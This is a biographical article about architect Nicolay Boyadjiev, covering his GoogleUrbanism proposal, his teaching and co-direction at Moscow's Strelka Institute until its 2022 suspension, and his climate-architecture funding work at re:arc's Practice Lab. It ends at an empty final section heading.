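# Nicolay Boyadjiev: from architecture and the Strelka Institute to Antikythera

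## Architectural training, a Montreal hospital and GoogleUrbanism

Nicolay Boyadjiev is an architect and creative director who has spent most of his working life setting up and running schools, funding programmes and research institutes. He trained in Montreal and worked there on one of the largest hospital projects in North America. In 2016, with three fellow researchers at a Moscow design school, he produced GoogleUrbanism, a proposal for Google to pay cities a share of what it earns from people looking at their phones in public space. The record of his career consists mostly of his own interviews and of short profiles by institutions that hosted or employed him. The main dates are these:

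- 2011: graduates from McGill University in Montreal. Art Hub Copenhagen's *Nicolay Boyadjiev* lists a Bachelor of Science and a Masters in Architecture.
- 2011 to 2015: works in a large architecture firm, partly on the CHUM hospital in Montreal.
- Late 2015: joins the Strelka Institute, a non-profit design school in Moscow, as a student-researcher.
- Spring 2016: develops GoogleUrbanism there.
- 2017: by now a design tutor at Strelka. Some time after October 2020, when Graphic Days' *Nicolay Boyadjiev* still listed him as faculty and tutor, he becomes co-director of its postgraduate programme with the philosopher Benjamin Bratton.
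- February 2022: the programme stops when Russia invades Ukraine.
- April 2022: starts helping to set up re:arc institute, a Copenhagen philanthropic organisation for climate and architecture, where he leads the Practice Lab, its fund for built projects.
- Early 2025: becomes Design Director of Antikythera, a think tank for the philosophy of technology. Scratching the Surface's *Nicolay Boyadjiev* (2025), a podcast page, still gave his Copenhagen post on 22 January. Art Hub Copenhagen gave the new one by 12 May.

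### McGill and the hospital

Boyadjiev told David Basulto of the website ArchDaily that McGill's architecture school was good but relatively conservative. In 2026 he told gigadesignstudio, in *Discourse™ X Nicolay Boyadjiev*, that he had been a mediocre student there, which he attributed more to a poor feel for academic politics than to rebellion. Digital Earth, an arts fellowship where he ran a workshop in 2021, lists design studios at McGill among his teaching.

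After graduating, he joined a large corporate firm and contributed design work to libraries, sports venues, university campuses and the Centre hospitalier de l'Université de Montréal (CHUM). The hospital fills two city blocks downtown and has three million square feet (about 279,000 square metres) of floor space, according to Dezeen's *Cannon Design and NEUF Architectes complete massive urban hospital for Montreal*. Boyadjiev counts 22 storeys. The design magazine Azure reported 772 single-bed rooms, 39 operating theatres, a cost of $2 billion, and years of delay and budget trouble. According to World-Architects' *Centre Hospitalier de l'Université de Montréal* (2017), work began in 2009, the architects announced the end of the first phase in September 2017, and CHUM is the largest healthcare public-private partnership in Canadian history, meaning that private companies took on a public building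 under contract.

His role in the hospital project is hard to determine. He says he was part of a multidisciplinary team, but does not say which parts of the building he drew or which firm employed him. Architecture Prize's *Centre hospitalier de l'Université de Montréal's academic medical hub* credits two firms with the design and two others with reviewing it, drawing up the construction documents and supervising the work.

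Boyadjiev's accounts of how long he stayed differ. He told Basulto that he stayed for the first five years after graduation. In *On Means, Ends, and Infrastructural Realism* (2021), he said he spent "over half a decade" on the hospital alone, and in 2026 he told gigadesignstudio that he had spent "almost a decade" in a large corporate office. The hospital project did take nearly a decade, but the longer figures for his own time don't fit the dates. He finished his degree in 2011 and, according to the 2026 interview, arrived at Strelka in late 2015. He told Basulto that he quit his job to go there, which leaves about four and a half years at most, so "five years" is a fair rounding. Office work as a student might add a little to the total, though he mentions none.

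Boyadjiev learned mostly about paperwork from working on CHUM. He told Basulto that contracts, ordinances, permits, insurance bonds and politics were among the "real forces" behind buildings, and that many of them lie well beyond what architects control or learn at school. A contract sets who pays when a plan changes, a permit sets what may go on the site, and a bond guarantees the client money if a builder fails to finish, which affects which builders can take the job. Other people have therefore made many of the important decisions before anyone draws a ward. Boyadjiev gives no example of a clause or permit that altered this hospital. He concluded that if these documents shape buildings, then writing them, and setting up the organisations that write them, is also design work.

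In his 2021 account, he also said that a team working on a hospital spends its days dealing with pipes, machines and technical limits while keeping the patient "in the back of your mind", and that the patient is better off for it. The second lesson he drew was that a method can produce a humane result without putting human feelings or values first at every step. The same idea caused most of the trouble with GoogleUrbanism.

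### How GoogleUrbanism would work

Boyadjiev arrived at Strelka as the Dutch architect Rem Koolhaas was finishing his time directing the teaching programme. He made GoogleUrbanism there with Harshavardhan Bhat, Kirill Rostovsky and Andréa Savard-Beaudoin, and all four share the credit for "ideation and design". The project is a work of speculative design, the practice of designing proposals for possible futures to test ideas, whether or not anyone intends to build them. Its subject is the attention economy, the business of earning money from what people look at and the data they leave behind. In the project, Google is the owner of a platform, a digital system such as Google Maps that connects many users on terms its owner sets.

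GoogleUrbanism starts from the premise that people often look at adverts on their phones in streets and stations that the public pays for. Google earns money from this, but none of it goes to those places. In a 2017 interview with Janie Green in *Google Urbanism*, Boyadjiev argued that a company that takes attention and data from a public place should pay a royalty, as a mining company pays the state for the ore it takes. He also compared the idea to toll roads, because the money would go back into the place where it was earned.

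Under the scheme, the city, as the body responsible for a public space, would license the extraction of what the project calls "presence", meaning the attention and data of the people there. *Public extraction*, from the trend-forecasting service LSN Global, reported that the licence would be built into Google Maps, which already contains the boundaries of streets and squares. Each time Google earned money from a phone inside the licensed area, the system would record the sum against that area. Boyadjiev told Vega de Santiago and Dellanoce in *GoogleUrbanism*, an interview for the architecture magazine Volume, that part of the returns would go back to the space as a dividend for upkeep and improvement. The four designers addressed the plan to Google in an open letter to Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of its parent company, Alphabet. They wrote to Google because, as Boyadjiev said,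 a city has no technical means of doing any of this.

The size of the share is unclear. Boyadjiev told Vega de Santiago and Dellanoce that Google might give back "25% of its revenue to the city", but did not specify which revenue. Taken literally, that would include revenue from people using Google at home, which does not fit a scheme based on public space. Earlier in the same conversation he spoke of "part of" the returns from a given space, and to Green he spoke of a fraction of Google's profits. *Nicolay Boyadjiev*, an entry in the HIVE 50 list of Builder, a trade magazine for American housebuilders, instead describes advertisers paying an additional amount for certain spaces, in which case Google would give up nothing.

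A hypothetical example, with figures that do not come from the project, illustrates how much Google might earn from people waiting at one bus stop. If 200 people a day each wait ten minutes and see two adverts on a Google service, and each advert earns Google one cent, Google would earn $4 a day, or $1,460 a year.

| What the 25% is a share of | Paid to the bus stop each year | Who bears the cost |
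|---|---|---|
| Google's revenue at the stop | $365 | Google |
| Google's profit at the stop, if profit is 30% of revenue | $109.50 | Google |
| A surcharge on top of the advertisers' bill | $365 | Advertisers |

The first reading is closest to how Boyadjiev describes the scheme, and it yields a dollar a day. At ten cents an advert, it would yield ten dollars. How much city maintenance GoogleUrbanism could fund depends on the price per advert, which he does not give in his interviews. He also does not say what happens when someone sees an advert at the bus stop and buys the product at home.

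Boyadjiev says people check their phones most in dull places, so bus stops, stations and plain streets, which tend to be short of funds, would gain the most, while a really exciting square might earn little. This is hard to reconcile with the loop in Builder's account, where better spaces draw bigger crowds and so more income. If Boyadjiev is right about boredom, spending the dividend on making a place more interesting could reduce its next dividend.

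The team also imagined an architecture practice becoming custodian of one area for some years, providing basic design services there for free and taking its income from the area's dividends. The practice would then have reason to make small repairs over a long period and would not need to keep seeking commissions for new buildings.

### Why the street gets the money

Boyadjiev told Green that the payment should go to the space, not to the person holding the phone. In the project, people are the "raw material" of a space. People who hear of the scheme often assume that users should be paid, and LSN Global summarised the project as a call to share profits with them.

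He explained how a space can be a user in a later conversation with the designer Anastasia Kubrak, *On Reverberations of Feedback Loops*. To a platform, a user is anything it can register, recognise or address. This includes a person with an account, a car, a sensor, or a group of things that the system handles as one. One such group is a bus stop between eight and nine in the morning, where the people waiting, their phones, a passing driverless car and an electronic billboard share one address on the map. If the system can address the stop, it can credit money to it.

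Boyadjiev gives two practical reasons for wanting this. The first is that some value has no obvious individual owner. When a self-driving car records a street, the carmaker, the sensor maker and the passengers could all claim the data, and he asks why the street should not also have a claim, on behalf of the public. The second reason is privacy. He suggests that adding up activity by place might avoid accounting for each person separately, but he does not develop the idea.

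He was more cautious about what being a user does to people. He told Kubrak that a shopper who pays by card helps to redesign the shop, because the records influence the next layout. He found this unintended agency interesting, but its politics worried him. He thought people who know they are being observed may stop making choices and expect the system to work out what they want, and that designers should argue against this. Yet GoogleUrbanism pays out on this sort of passive record, which people at the bus stop produce without deciding to fund it.

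GoogleUrbanism could succeed without Google's agreement. Boyadjiev told Vega de Santiago and Dellanoce that it was "idea-technology", a concept that changes how people act, as opposed to "thing-technology", which is a device. People throw away a broken device, but an idea can circulate forever even if it is broken. He told gigadesignstudio that he had read about this distinction somewhere as a student. The four designers therefore concentrated on making a memorable claim, with a title he cheerfully described as clickbait and an advert that called people glued to their phones "The New Civic Heroes". The project would succeed if the public came to believe that digital value always comes from some physical place, and that the place deserves a share.

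This is a reasonable aim for a piece of communication, but almost any reaction would meet it, whether or not the licence is a good idea. Boyadjiev told Green that the technology critic Evgeny Morozov had attacked the project in the Guardian as camouflage for a corporate takeover of cities. Boyadjiev said he was as happy with this as with praise, because it started the right conversation.

### The surveillance objection

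Boyadjiev says the usual complaint about GoogleUrbanism is that it embraces surveillance and does Google's work for it. Green put a sharper version to him, that partnerships between cities and technology companies could lead to more government surveillance.

He replied that the tracking was already happening. Following the scholar Shoshana Zuboff, he described data capture as a structural part of the present economy that effort alone cannot remove. He said that architects who declare their opposition change nothing and let the companies set the terms. He thought Google had grown before the law caught up, that tax rules would eventually tighten, and that the company might prefer to offer a deal first. He granted that collaboration was "potentially damaging, but not necessarily more so than a lack of collaboration". When Dellanoce asked why young designers should give their ideas to a corporation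 that could simply take them, he answered that others will co-opt any good idea, so designers should plan the terms on which that happens.

He also told Vega de Santiago and Dellanoce what could go wrong. A city that earns money from attention might deliberately create inefficiencies, such as traffic jams, so that people spend longer watching cat videos in public space. It might also find new reasons to expropriate land or, more positively, build community centres and public housing to bring in revenue.

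If the city halved the bus service at the invented stop, people would wait twenty minutes and see four adverts each, and the dividend would double to $730 a year. Passengers would spend about 12,000 more hours a year waiting, so the extra $365 works out at roughly three cents for each hour lost. No sane transport department would accept that trade at these prices, but the incentive to make people wait still exists, and it grows with the price of an advert.

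His reply does not address that direction. It works well against a critic who offers only disapproval, because the data collection continues either way and the licence at least gets the city something. But the licence also gives a public body a financial interest in more phone use and more tracking. If the council later wanted to ban adverts based on location, or make it easier for residents to opt out, either measure would cut its own maintenance budget. A tax on Google's local revenue would create a weaker version of the same interest. A flat rent for each licensed street would create hardly any, and would not require anyone to locate phones. Boyadjiev mentions tax as a pressure that might get Google to negotiate, but in these interviews he does not compare it with the licence as a way of raising the money.

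Another weakness is that the city would depend on Google's figures for its own income, since, as Boyadjiev admits, only Google could measure what a place had earned. The comparison with mining is also shaky, because ore stays in the ground until somebody digs it up, whereas people bring their attention to the bus stop and take it with them when they leave. Under the scheme, they would receive no payment and have no say in it, only the use of a better bus stop.

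He has a partial answer to the last point. If presence is worth money, people can apply pressure by withholding it, and those who switched on an ad-blocker in the street would cost the city money. He also imagined Greenpeace holding the temporary licence for a demonstration and collecting the dividends its crowd produced. This would require Google to keep a commercial record of the phones present at a political demonstration, which is close to what worried Green.

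So his reply shows that he doesn't admire surveillance, but not that the licence would restrain it. He nearly acknowledged this when he told Kubrak that GoogleUrbanism is "still a market-driven feedback loop". He defended the choice on practical grounds, arguing that existing loops work and that those designers invent from scratch tend not to.

### What became of it

Boyadjiev presented the student proposal at conferences, including a Moscow Urban Forum event, and told Green that New York's parks commissioner, Mitchell Silver, had tweeted about it. Builder's entry credits him alone with the concept and describes a website to track and charge advertisers as though the team already had it running. In 2017, however, Boyadjiev called a model with live data and revenue for a real location "the next logical step" and said he was open to collaborators. As far as he knew, Google had not noticed the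 project. He and his colleagues planned to relaunch it for the company's twentieth anniversary in September 2018, but there is no sign that they did, or that any city tried the licence.

Google's sister company Sidewalk Labs was meanwhile planning Quayside, a district on the Toronto waterfront, and Replica, a computer model of how people and cars move. Boyadjiev told Kubrak that GoogleUrbanism had anticipated this use of the map as a simulation, though he noted that the company promised anonymous data and no income from advertising there. In *Google urbanism 2010–2020*, a study of Sidewalk Labs and Google's broadband venture Fiber, Baykurt (2025) argues that Google deliberately kept its role in cities ambiguous so that it could go on testing new ventures. That would make Google a difficult partner for a licence meant to pay for street repairs year after year.

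The title was reused at least once, in *GOOGLE URBANISM FUNDING SUPERBLOCKS*, a project on a student blog at IAAC, an architecture school in Barcelona. In the project, designers earn money by selling data sets about a space as well as charging for their services. Boyadjiev has been visiting faculty at the school, but it is unknown whether he contributed to the project. He grew more doubtful about speculative design. Looking back on these years, he told Basulto that speculative design for its own sake, cut off from reality, was no less conventional than the corporate building work he had left.

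## Teaching and directing at the Strelka Institute, 2016 to 2022

Boyadjiev arrived at the Strelka Institute for Media, Architecture and Design in late 2015. The journalist and entrepreneur Ilya Tsentsiper, the oligarch Alexander Mamut and Koolhaas had founded it in 2009, according to Lähteenmäki and Murawski, who study the rebuilding of Moscow's public spaces. Mamut funded the school, The Architect's Newspaper reported in 2022, and chaired its board of trustees. The school had a courtyard for public talks, and a bar whose profits were meant to help fund the institute, according to The Moscow Times' *Teaching Better Russian Cities in English for Free*.

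Koolhaas was a large part of what drew Boyadjiev to Strelka. Boyadjiev told gigadesignstudio that he had been obsessed with Koolhaas as a student and liked the promise of a school that treated its own teaching as something to design. He stayed on after his time as a student-researcher, became a design tutor, and helped build what he calls the school he wished he could have attended.

Boyadjiev held his later title of co-director for about sixteen months at most before the school stopped. In autumn 2020, Strelka's call for applicants, e-flux's *Apply by November 10 to join the 5-months tuition-free postgraduate research program*, named Benjamin Bratton as sole director and listed Boyadjiev among the faculty. Digital Earth called him co-director in 2021, and that autumn the next call, e-flux's *The Terraforming 2022*, named both men as directors. He was probably doing much of the job before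 he had the title, because in October 2020 Graphic Days described him as a tutor who "co-curates and co-runs" the programme.

### Bratton's brief and the division of work

Bratton, an American sociologist and design theorist, took over as programme director in 2016. He was then a tenured professor at the University of California, San Diego, where he had developed a programme in speculative design. His book *The Stack*, published that year, treats the world's computing as a single structure that nobody planned. Strelka Institute's *The New Normal* (2016), the manifesto for his first programme in Moscow, lists the parts of this structure: ecological flows, computing infrastructure, cities, systems of addresses, interfaces, and users, human or not. Boyadjiev later used the same vocabulary to explain how GoogleUrbanism could treat a bus stop as a user.

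The manifesto's main argument is that people are building technologies faster than they can find words for them. For example, people called the car a "horseless carriage" and now call a city full of sensors a "smart city". Such comparisons help at first but mislead as the new thing grows less like the old one. The manifesto rejects pulling the "emergency brake" on technology as hopeless and calls for students to help write a better "glossary of the present".

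*Between method and sensitivity. Conversation with Olga Tenisheva and Nicolay Boyadjiev* (Goldin, 2019) is an interview in which Tenisheva, Strelka's executive director for education, explained how the work was divided. Bratton wrote the brief, which defined a subject but did not set a problem to solve. Tenisheva had planned and coordinated the postgraduate programme since 2016. Boyadjiev worked with students on their designs, and his 2020 title, "Program Design & Education tutor", suggests that he also worked on the design of the course. Tenisheva said "we" had designed the curriculum, whereas CLOT Magazine (2017) credited Bratton alone with designing and leading the programme. It is unclear how much of the curriculum Boyadjiev designed.

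Boyadjiev told Basulto that Strelka called its approach "para-academic", meaning it worked in parallel with universities, not against them. The school had no full-time faculty pursuing an agenda over many years. It brought in academics and other experts for a particular purpose and period. In 2017 they included the media theorist Lev Manovich, the Yale architect and writer Keller Easterling, and the Amsterdam design studio Metahaven.

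This arrangement let the school change its subject quickly, but it also meant that nobody stayed to work on one question for a decade. Boyadjiev granted that universities have an important role for people who think "deeply for longer periods of time". Tenisheva said the programme had no formal accreditation or assessment. The students already had degrees and several years of work experience, so this probably mattered less to them than it would have to undergraduates.

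### The New Normal and The Terraforming

The New Normal ran for three cohorts, from 2017 to 2019. The call for the first, e-flux's *The New Normal* (2016), offered 30 students five months in Moscow with free tuition and a stipend of $600 a month. They began with modules on data analysis, on virtual reality and sensing, and on cities in science fiction. In a module called "platform design", they learned to use branding, storytelling, irony and "sleight-of-hand" to turn an audience into users or believers, much as GoogleUrbanism had tried to do the year before.

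The teams then had six weeks for a final project in a medium of their choice. Tenisheva mentioned software prototypes, video games, film essays, research papers and strategic reports. CLOT Magazine lists seven projects from the first year, an average of about four people each for 30 students.

One of the seven, *SHIFT* (2017), by Arthur Röing Baer, Christian Lavista, Dmitry Alferov and Liza Dorrer, dealt with the automation of Russian trucking. Dorrer, Alferov and colleagues (2019) explained in *Shift* that the biggest ports were already almost fully automated and that trucks were the next link in the supply chain. They proposed turning the truckers' union into a platform that would collect its members' data in one place and become more useful as more drivers joined. This would give the drivers a stake in automation before it took their jobs.

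In GoogleUrbanism, people at the bus stop produce the value but have no say in the scheme. SHIFT addresses this weakness with a union, which can bargain and whose members can vote out its leaders. However, a drivers' union loses members as trucks become driverless, so it would have to secure its claim on the data early. The team's short summary does not explain how the union would do this or how it would pay people who had lost their jobs.

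The Terraforming replaced The New Normal in 2020. Terraforming a planet means altering it until it can support life like Earth's, and Bratton's premise was that people will have to do this to Earth to keep it habitable. The first year was about remaking the planet, the second about remaking its inhabitants, and the third, in 2022, was to return to buildings and other artificial environments.

The two programmes resembled each other, but some of the figures belong to only one of them:

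| | The New Normal | The Terraforming |
|---|---|---|
| Cohorts | 2017, 2018, 2019 | 2020, 2021, and 2022 (suspended) |
| Researchers per cohort | 30 in 2017 | 30 |
| Length | Five months | Five months |
| Money | No fee; $600 a month in 2017 | No fee; a monthly stipend |
| Final design phase | Six weeks | Three months, as planned for 2022 |
| Usual results | Software, games, films, papers, reports | Films, written proposals, design presentations |

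In July 2020 nine teams and four remote fellows presented the first year's work online. ArchDaily's *The Terraforming* lists a legal framework for outer space, a plan to store 1,000 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide in Siberia (roughly 25 years of the world's emissions at present rates), and *Black Almanac*, 31 steps towards a viable food system by 2050.

Andrea Provenzano, Philip Maughan and Nikolai Medvedenko made *Black Almanac* as a long scrolling website, which Provenzano described as a database of the ideas they had come across in the first weeks of the course. The entries include algae caviar, the history of fertiliser, and filtering wastewater with spirulina. Maughan told MOLD, in *Black Almanac Speculates on Planetary Food Futures*, that he wanted a subject he could discuss with his father without a blank look. The pandemic cancelled the team's research trips and left them working remotely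 between Berlin and Moscow. It also disrupted industrial food production while they were studying it, and Provenzano thought they had done more research than they otherwise would have.

Goldin asked whether a school whose projects stay on paper has a problem finishing things. Boyadjiev replied that a final project was the "first public presentation" of an idea, and that sharing and extending an idea is also a way of completing it. By this standard nearly every project succeeds, as GoogleUrbanism did. He was more critical when he spoke to Basulto a few years later, saying that some projects were still active but most could not continue without the institute's support. SHIFT lasted at least until 2019, when its team, which by then listed a Berlin address, entered it in a European call for ideas.

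Boyadjiev also edited *The New Normal* (Park Books, 2020), a record of the first programme, with Bratton and the editor Nick Axel. According to the publisher, the book contains 22 student projects and 17 contributions from invited researchers and designers. *Strelka Institute's Three-Year Research Agenda Culminates with The New Normal*, an article in the design magazine Metropolis, found the theme abstruse and doubted that the work was as practical as Bratton maintained, but welcomed the book's call for humility in planning cities.

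### Infrastructural realism

In March 2021 Boyadjiev ran a workshop for Digital Earth's fellows on what he called "infrastructural realism", which he described as an attitude and not a full theory. In the interview that followed, he argued that people already live inside layers of technical and ecological systems, and that the future "will not be 'resisted' into shape". He therefore thought designers who want influence should learn how these systems work and change the terms on which they operate. He expected this to involve a good deal of maintenance and other "boring" work, because all design is redesign and nobody starts with an empty site.

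He then distinguished humane ends from human-centred means, which designers often assume must go together. His counterexample was the Montreal hospital. Sewers are an even clearer example, since engineers design them around gradients and flow rates, and they protect thousands of people from cholera.

He also distrusted the word "human", because societies have often used it to exclude people. He thought debates between "top-down" and "bottom-up" solutions missed the point, since an action can have an effect without being passed up or down a hierarchy.

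The distinction between ends and means is sound, but the hospital is an easy case because everyone involved agrees on what it is for, and doctors and patients soon notice if it fails. An advertising platform is also complicated machinery that its engineers can improve without thinking about anyone's feelings, but its owner decides what the improvement is for. Infrastructural realism gives designers a reason to work inside such systems but no guidance on what to do when the owner's ends are bad. This was a practical problem in Moscow, where the government was the biggest client for new public space.

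### Money, Moscow and freedom

Looking back in 2026, Boyadjiev gave gigadesignstudio two reasons for Strelka's freedom. Moscow was far enough from the circuit of Milan, Berlin, London, New York and Venice that people could think aloud without much risk to their reputations. The school also had private capital that "never micromanaged the research agenda". He added that public speech in Russia was "ideologically supervised", so Strelka expressed its position through the way it was set up and not through manifestos. (It did publish one in 2016.)

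The claim about distance is only partly convincing. Strelka taught the programme in English, recruited through international art and design sites, and hired its visitors from places such as Yale and the Southern California Institute of Architecture. Its 2016 call advertised a special mention at the Venice Biennale and a place on the Italian magazine Domus's list of the 100 best architecture schools. In these respects, Strelka was part of the circuit. Distance may still have made daily conversation freer, which is his main claim, but only people who worked there could confirm it.

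Strelka's funding is more complicated, because the name covered two organisations. The school described itself in e-flux's *Strelka Institute for Media, Architecture and Design* as independent of both the state and the market. By 2013 it had also produced a consultancy, KB Strelka, which worked for the state. Architizer's *Moscow Street* reports that the city government gave the firm a huge programme of street redevelopment from 2015 to 2018. According to Lähteenmäki and Murawski, the firm grew from about a dozen employees in 2013 to more than 350 by 2018. It also managed the Zaryadye Park project, beside the Kremlin, from the design competition to completion.

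Most of the published criticism concerns this firm. The opposition politician Alexei Navalny wrote on his blog that it had received city contracts worth 1.8 billion roubles through a corrupt procedure, and asked how much each partner was paid. His post gives no evidence about how the city awarded the contracts. The activist Svyatoslav Murunov told Murawski that KB Strelka behaved "like colonizers", copying Moscow's approach into provincial towns. In 2018 its chief economist complained in the newspaper Kommersant that Russian cities were gentrifying too slowly.

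In the broadest argument, Lähteenmäki and Murawski see Moscow's new pavements and parks as a way to make the city comfortable for middle-class residents who might otherwise join protests, while strengthening the centre's power over the rest of the country. openDemocracy's *The battle for Moscow* made a similar criticism in 2016, arguing that the state's contracts with creative professionals were more about buying their loyalty than their services. These critics agree with Boyadjiev that infrastructure is a form of politics, but they object to whose politics it served.

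Boyadjiev's posts were at the school, and it is unclear whether any of the consultancy's income reached it. Navalny, openDemocracy and The Architect's Newspaper do not describe Mamut or the city rewriting a research brief, so "never micromanaged" may well be accurate. But The Architect's Newspaper pointed out that oligarchs' wealth depends on their connections to the state, so the institutions they fund face the same political limits as government ones. It described Strelka as progressive in its aims and "apolitical on the surface". The school could apparently propose new laws for outer space or a different food system, but it could not expect to keep operating if it openly opposed the government.

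Bratton defended the bargain by arguing that cities outlast the regimes that build them, so good public spaces and well-trained designers would remain when the politics changed. This is a reasonable bet, but a regime can also use the same designs for its own ends. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Russian deputy prime minister Marat Khusnullin proposed replacing the ruins of the Azovstal steelworks in occupied Mariupol with a park modelled on Zaryadye, according to Lähteenmäki and Murawski.

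### The suspension and how institutions should end

The third Terraforming cohort was due to start on 1 February 2022 with a field trip, followed by two months of online seminars. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, and Strelka posted "NO TO WAR" on social media the same day. On 28 February it suspended all its programmes. Archinect's *Prominent Russian architectural school Strelka Institute suspends activities* (2022) printed the statement, in which Strelka said it was "impermissible to carry on business as usual" while people in Ukraine were dying.

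Bratton told The Architect's Newspaper that administrators then received physical threats and that the school helped staff leave the country. Some alumni were under house arrest for their part in opposition movements. Critics abroad complained that the statement used the term "armed conflict" instead of "war", and Bratton responded with a personal statement directly blaming Vladimir Putin. An anonymous Moscow architecture editor thought closing was the wrong choice because Russians needed cultural life to continue.

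Strelka announced a suspension, but Boyadjiev now describes the institute as "abruptly dissolved". In 2026 he told gigadesignstudio that institutions fail most often because they do not "design the terms of their own dissolution", a lesson he said he had learned the hard way twice. In his view, an institution gradually becomes focused on its own survival, until payrolls, reports and reputation displace the work it was set up to do. He suggested that it may be time for an institution to close when its imitators become as good as it is, and that this should count as success.

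Boyadjiev explained the alternative by comparing two kinds of cell division. In mitosis, a cell copies itself, as a school does when it opens a satellite campus on the same template. Meiosis produces cells with half the parent's genes, which combine with others to form something new. Boyadjiev wants institutions to end as in meiosis, by passing on methods, vocabulary and people. He points to Strelka alumni who have started organisations in Berlin, Madrid, Amsterdam and London, and to Antikythera, which he calls a "composite offspring" of the Moscow model.

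Strelka did plan endings for its programmes. Each had a fixed term of about three years, after which the school moved on to another subject. The institute itself had no planned end date, and it closed in 2022 because of the war. Boyadjiev does not say what a planned ending would contain, but the events of 2022 suggest it would include money set aside to pay staff and stipends through a closure, a home for the archive, and somewhere for 30 researchers to finish a course that had barely begun.

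## The Practice Lab: funding climate architecture from Copenhagen

In April 2022, weeks after Strelka suspended its programmes, Boyadjiev joined the group setting up re:arc institute in Copenhagen. Its founder, Carla Cammilla Hjort, was a dancer and DJ before she started the research and design lab SPACE10. The Interogo Foundation funded the institute. Chan, reporting on re:arc's July 2023 events for the design magazine ICON, calls the foundation the owner of the IKEA group, while Metropolis' *Architecture Philanthropy Platform re:arc institute Announces 2024 Projects* calls it a part owner.

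The institute had three branches. One gave grants to non-profit community groups, another paid for events, courses and media under the heading of "public discourse", and the Practice Lab paid architects to build things. Boyadjiev led the lab with Olga Tenisheva, who had coordinated the postgraduate programme at Strelka. In early 2025, four of the institute's roughly twelve staff worked in the lab.

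### Why charities rarely pay architects

Boyadjiev told Chan that 2% of global philanthropy goes to limiting climate change, and that architecture projects receive 8% of that 2%. This is $1.60 of every $1,000 given. He attributes 40% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions to the built environment.

He gave Basulto several reasons for the gap. Most architecture studios are businesses ("non-non-profits", as he calls them), and foundations are used to funding charities. Funding cycles don't match the time a building takes, reporting is a burden on both sides, and neither has much experience with the other. Foundations that want to support architects tend to fund an award or a temporary pavilion.

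Architects wait for a client, enter competitions without pay, or chase small cultural grants. A town that floods every summer may know what it needs, and a local studio may know how to build it, but nobody can sign the contract and pay. The industry also avoids risk, so a new kind of project struggles to find backers until one has been built, a problem Boyadjiev summed up as "in order to build, you have to have built".

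In Montreal he had seen contracts and permits shape a hospital before anyone drew it. At re:arc he treated writing the contracts as the design project, with free advice from the Danish law firm Kromann Reumert. In an ordinary commission, one client pays the architect, writes the brief and owns the building. Instead, the lab paid, the studio and a local community wrote the brief, and the community became the owner. Boyadjiev said this arrangement was easy to describe but much harder to put into a contract.

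He told Hernández Gálvez (2025) that the lab's funding was closer to a commission than to an award or a grant. In his view, awards often do more for the organisation that gives them than for the winner, and a grant lets a studio pursue its own "dream project". A studio working for the lab had to answer to the people who would use the building.

### From shortlist to blueprint

In the first phase, research partners such as Space Caviar, Pragma and Kontextur looked for mid-sized practices that had already built things and earned the trust of a particular community, so they passed over both famous firms and recent graduates. For the first two funding rounds, the lab reviewed about 1,000 practices and invited 16. It then published all the profiles in an open directory with Non-Extractive Architecture, a Space Caviar project.

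Boyadjiev stressed that the 16 did not compete with each other, since each responded to a different place. This saved studios the unpaid work of entering a competition, work he knew from experience. But an acceptance rate of 1.6% is still very low, and the lab chose before most of the studios could make a case for themselves. In early 2025 the lab was working on a way for practices to express interest.

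Some studios assumed the invitation was spam, so the second phase began with convincing the chosen studio that it was real. The lab then paid the studio for three months, or up to four by 2025, to develop a proposal with a local community partner. The short final submission consisted of a summary, a presentation and a video of three to five minutes. In Arquine's *A project of projects* (2025), Boyadjiev said he had learned while teaching that concepts are often better after six weeks than after six months, because designers start second-guessing themselves.

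An advisory board checked each proposal against re:arc's mission and its plan for maintenance. When Boyadjiev spoke to Basulto, a little over a year after the lab began, the board had approved every proposal, so most of the selection happened when the lab picked the studios. Frequent meetings gave staff a chance to correct weak ideas early.

In the third phase, approved projects received up to €250,000 and had up to 24 months for development and construction. Boyadjiev told Arquine that ownership and upkeep had been the hardest legal questions. The lab would not proceed until a public body or other organisation had signed a contract to look after the result. This was sensible, because a community that is given a building also has to pay for its repairs. Boyadjiev does not mention a maintenance fund, so the new owners presumably had to find that money elsewhere.

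The fourth phase, "blueprinting", was still a plan when he spoke to Basulto. Each studio would publish its drawings, budget and timeline along with photographs and films. Another practice could then apply to build something similar, with mentoring from the original studio and a similar amount of funding from re:arc. He hoped this would let a four-person team have a wide effect by multiplying small projects without growing itself.

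Hernández Gálvez asked how a Danish funder working mainly in Latin America could avoid the shadow of colonialism. Boyadjiev replied that the lab never dictated a project's site, users or purpose. Architects and residents made the architectural decisions locally, while the legal design happened in Denmark. He told the online magazine EastEast that the lab worked mostly in the global South because climate damage is worse there and local people already have the skills to deal with it. The model gives local people more control than a competition with a foreign jury does. But re:arc still chose the studio before the community could decide anything, set the budget ceiling and could refuse to build.

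### The water garden at San Lucas Xolox

The lab's method is easiest to follow in San Lucas Xolox, a town in the north of the Basin of Mexico, between a hillside and a former lakebed. Rain runs off the hill and collects in the lower streets because little of the ground can absorb it. Architizer's *pooling xolox* traces the problem to four centuries of draining and piping water out of the basin, while EastEast attributes it to earthworks for a cancelled Mexico City airport. Both may have contributed.

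The community-run drinking water service in San Lucas Xolox wanted to keep the water in the town. Taller Capital, a Mexico City studio, had already worked there, and mooool's *Renovation of the historic center of San Lucas Xolox by Taller Capital* (2022) presents that earlier project. The Practice Lab backed the new scheme in 2023.

The studio used earth and stone to build two reservoirs, which store runoff, and two ponds, which let it soak into the ground. They occupy 6,750 square metres of communally held land and can take up to 3,500 cubic metres of water from one storm. That much water would lie about 36 centimetres deep across the roughly 9,770 square metres that the project protects from flooding.

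Architizer gives the system's annual volume as 10,500 cubic metres, equal to filling it three times, and says this supports irrigation of up to four hectares. Spread over four hectares, that is about 26 centimetres of water a year. Maize needs roughly two to three times as much, and some of the stored water soaks away first, so the system can only supplement the rain.

In the Holcim Foundation's *CityMakers Voices No.2* (2026), Taller Capital's co-founder Loreta Castro Reguera described a recent project that is very probably this one, although she did not name the town. A community had asked the studio to stop a main road from flooding and offered communal land. The studio also used the runoff for a public pool, with a shared kitchen, toilets and showers. Castro Reguera said the system had worked since the heavy rains of summer 2025 and the road no longer flooded. A senator had recently visited,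 and the government now wanted more projects like it.

This is the architect's own verdict after one rainy season, and she gives no before-and-after flood measurements. Still, the result she describes is close to what Boyadjiev had hoped for, a finished example that persuades officials to build others. The case also clarifies what he means by a project without a client. People in Xolox asked for the work and supplied the site, but they had no one to pay for it.

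### What the lab built and how it ended

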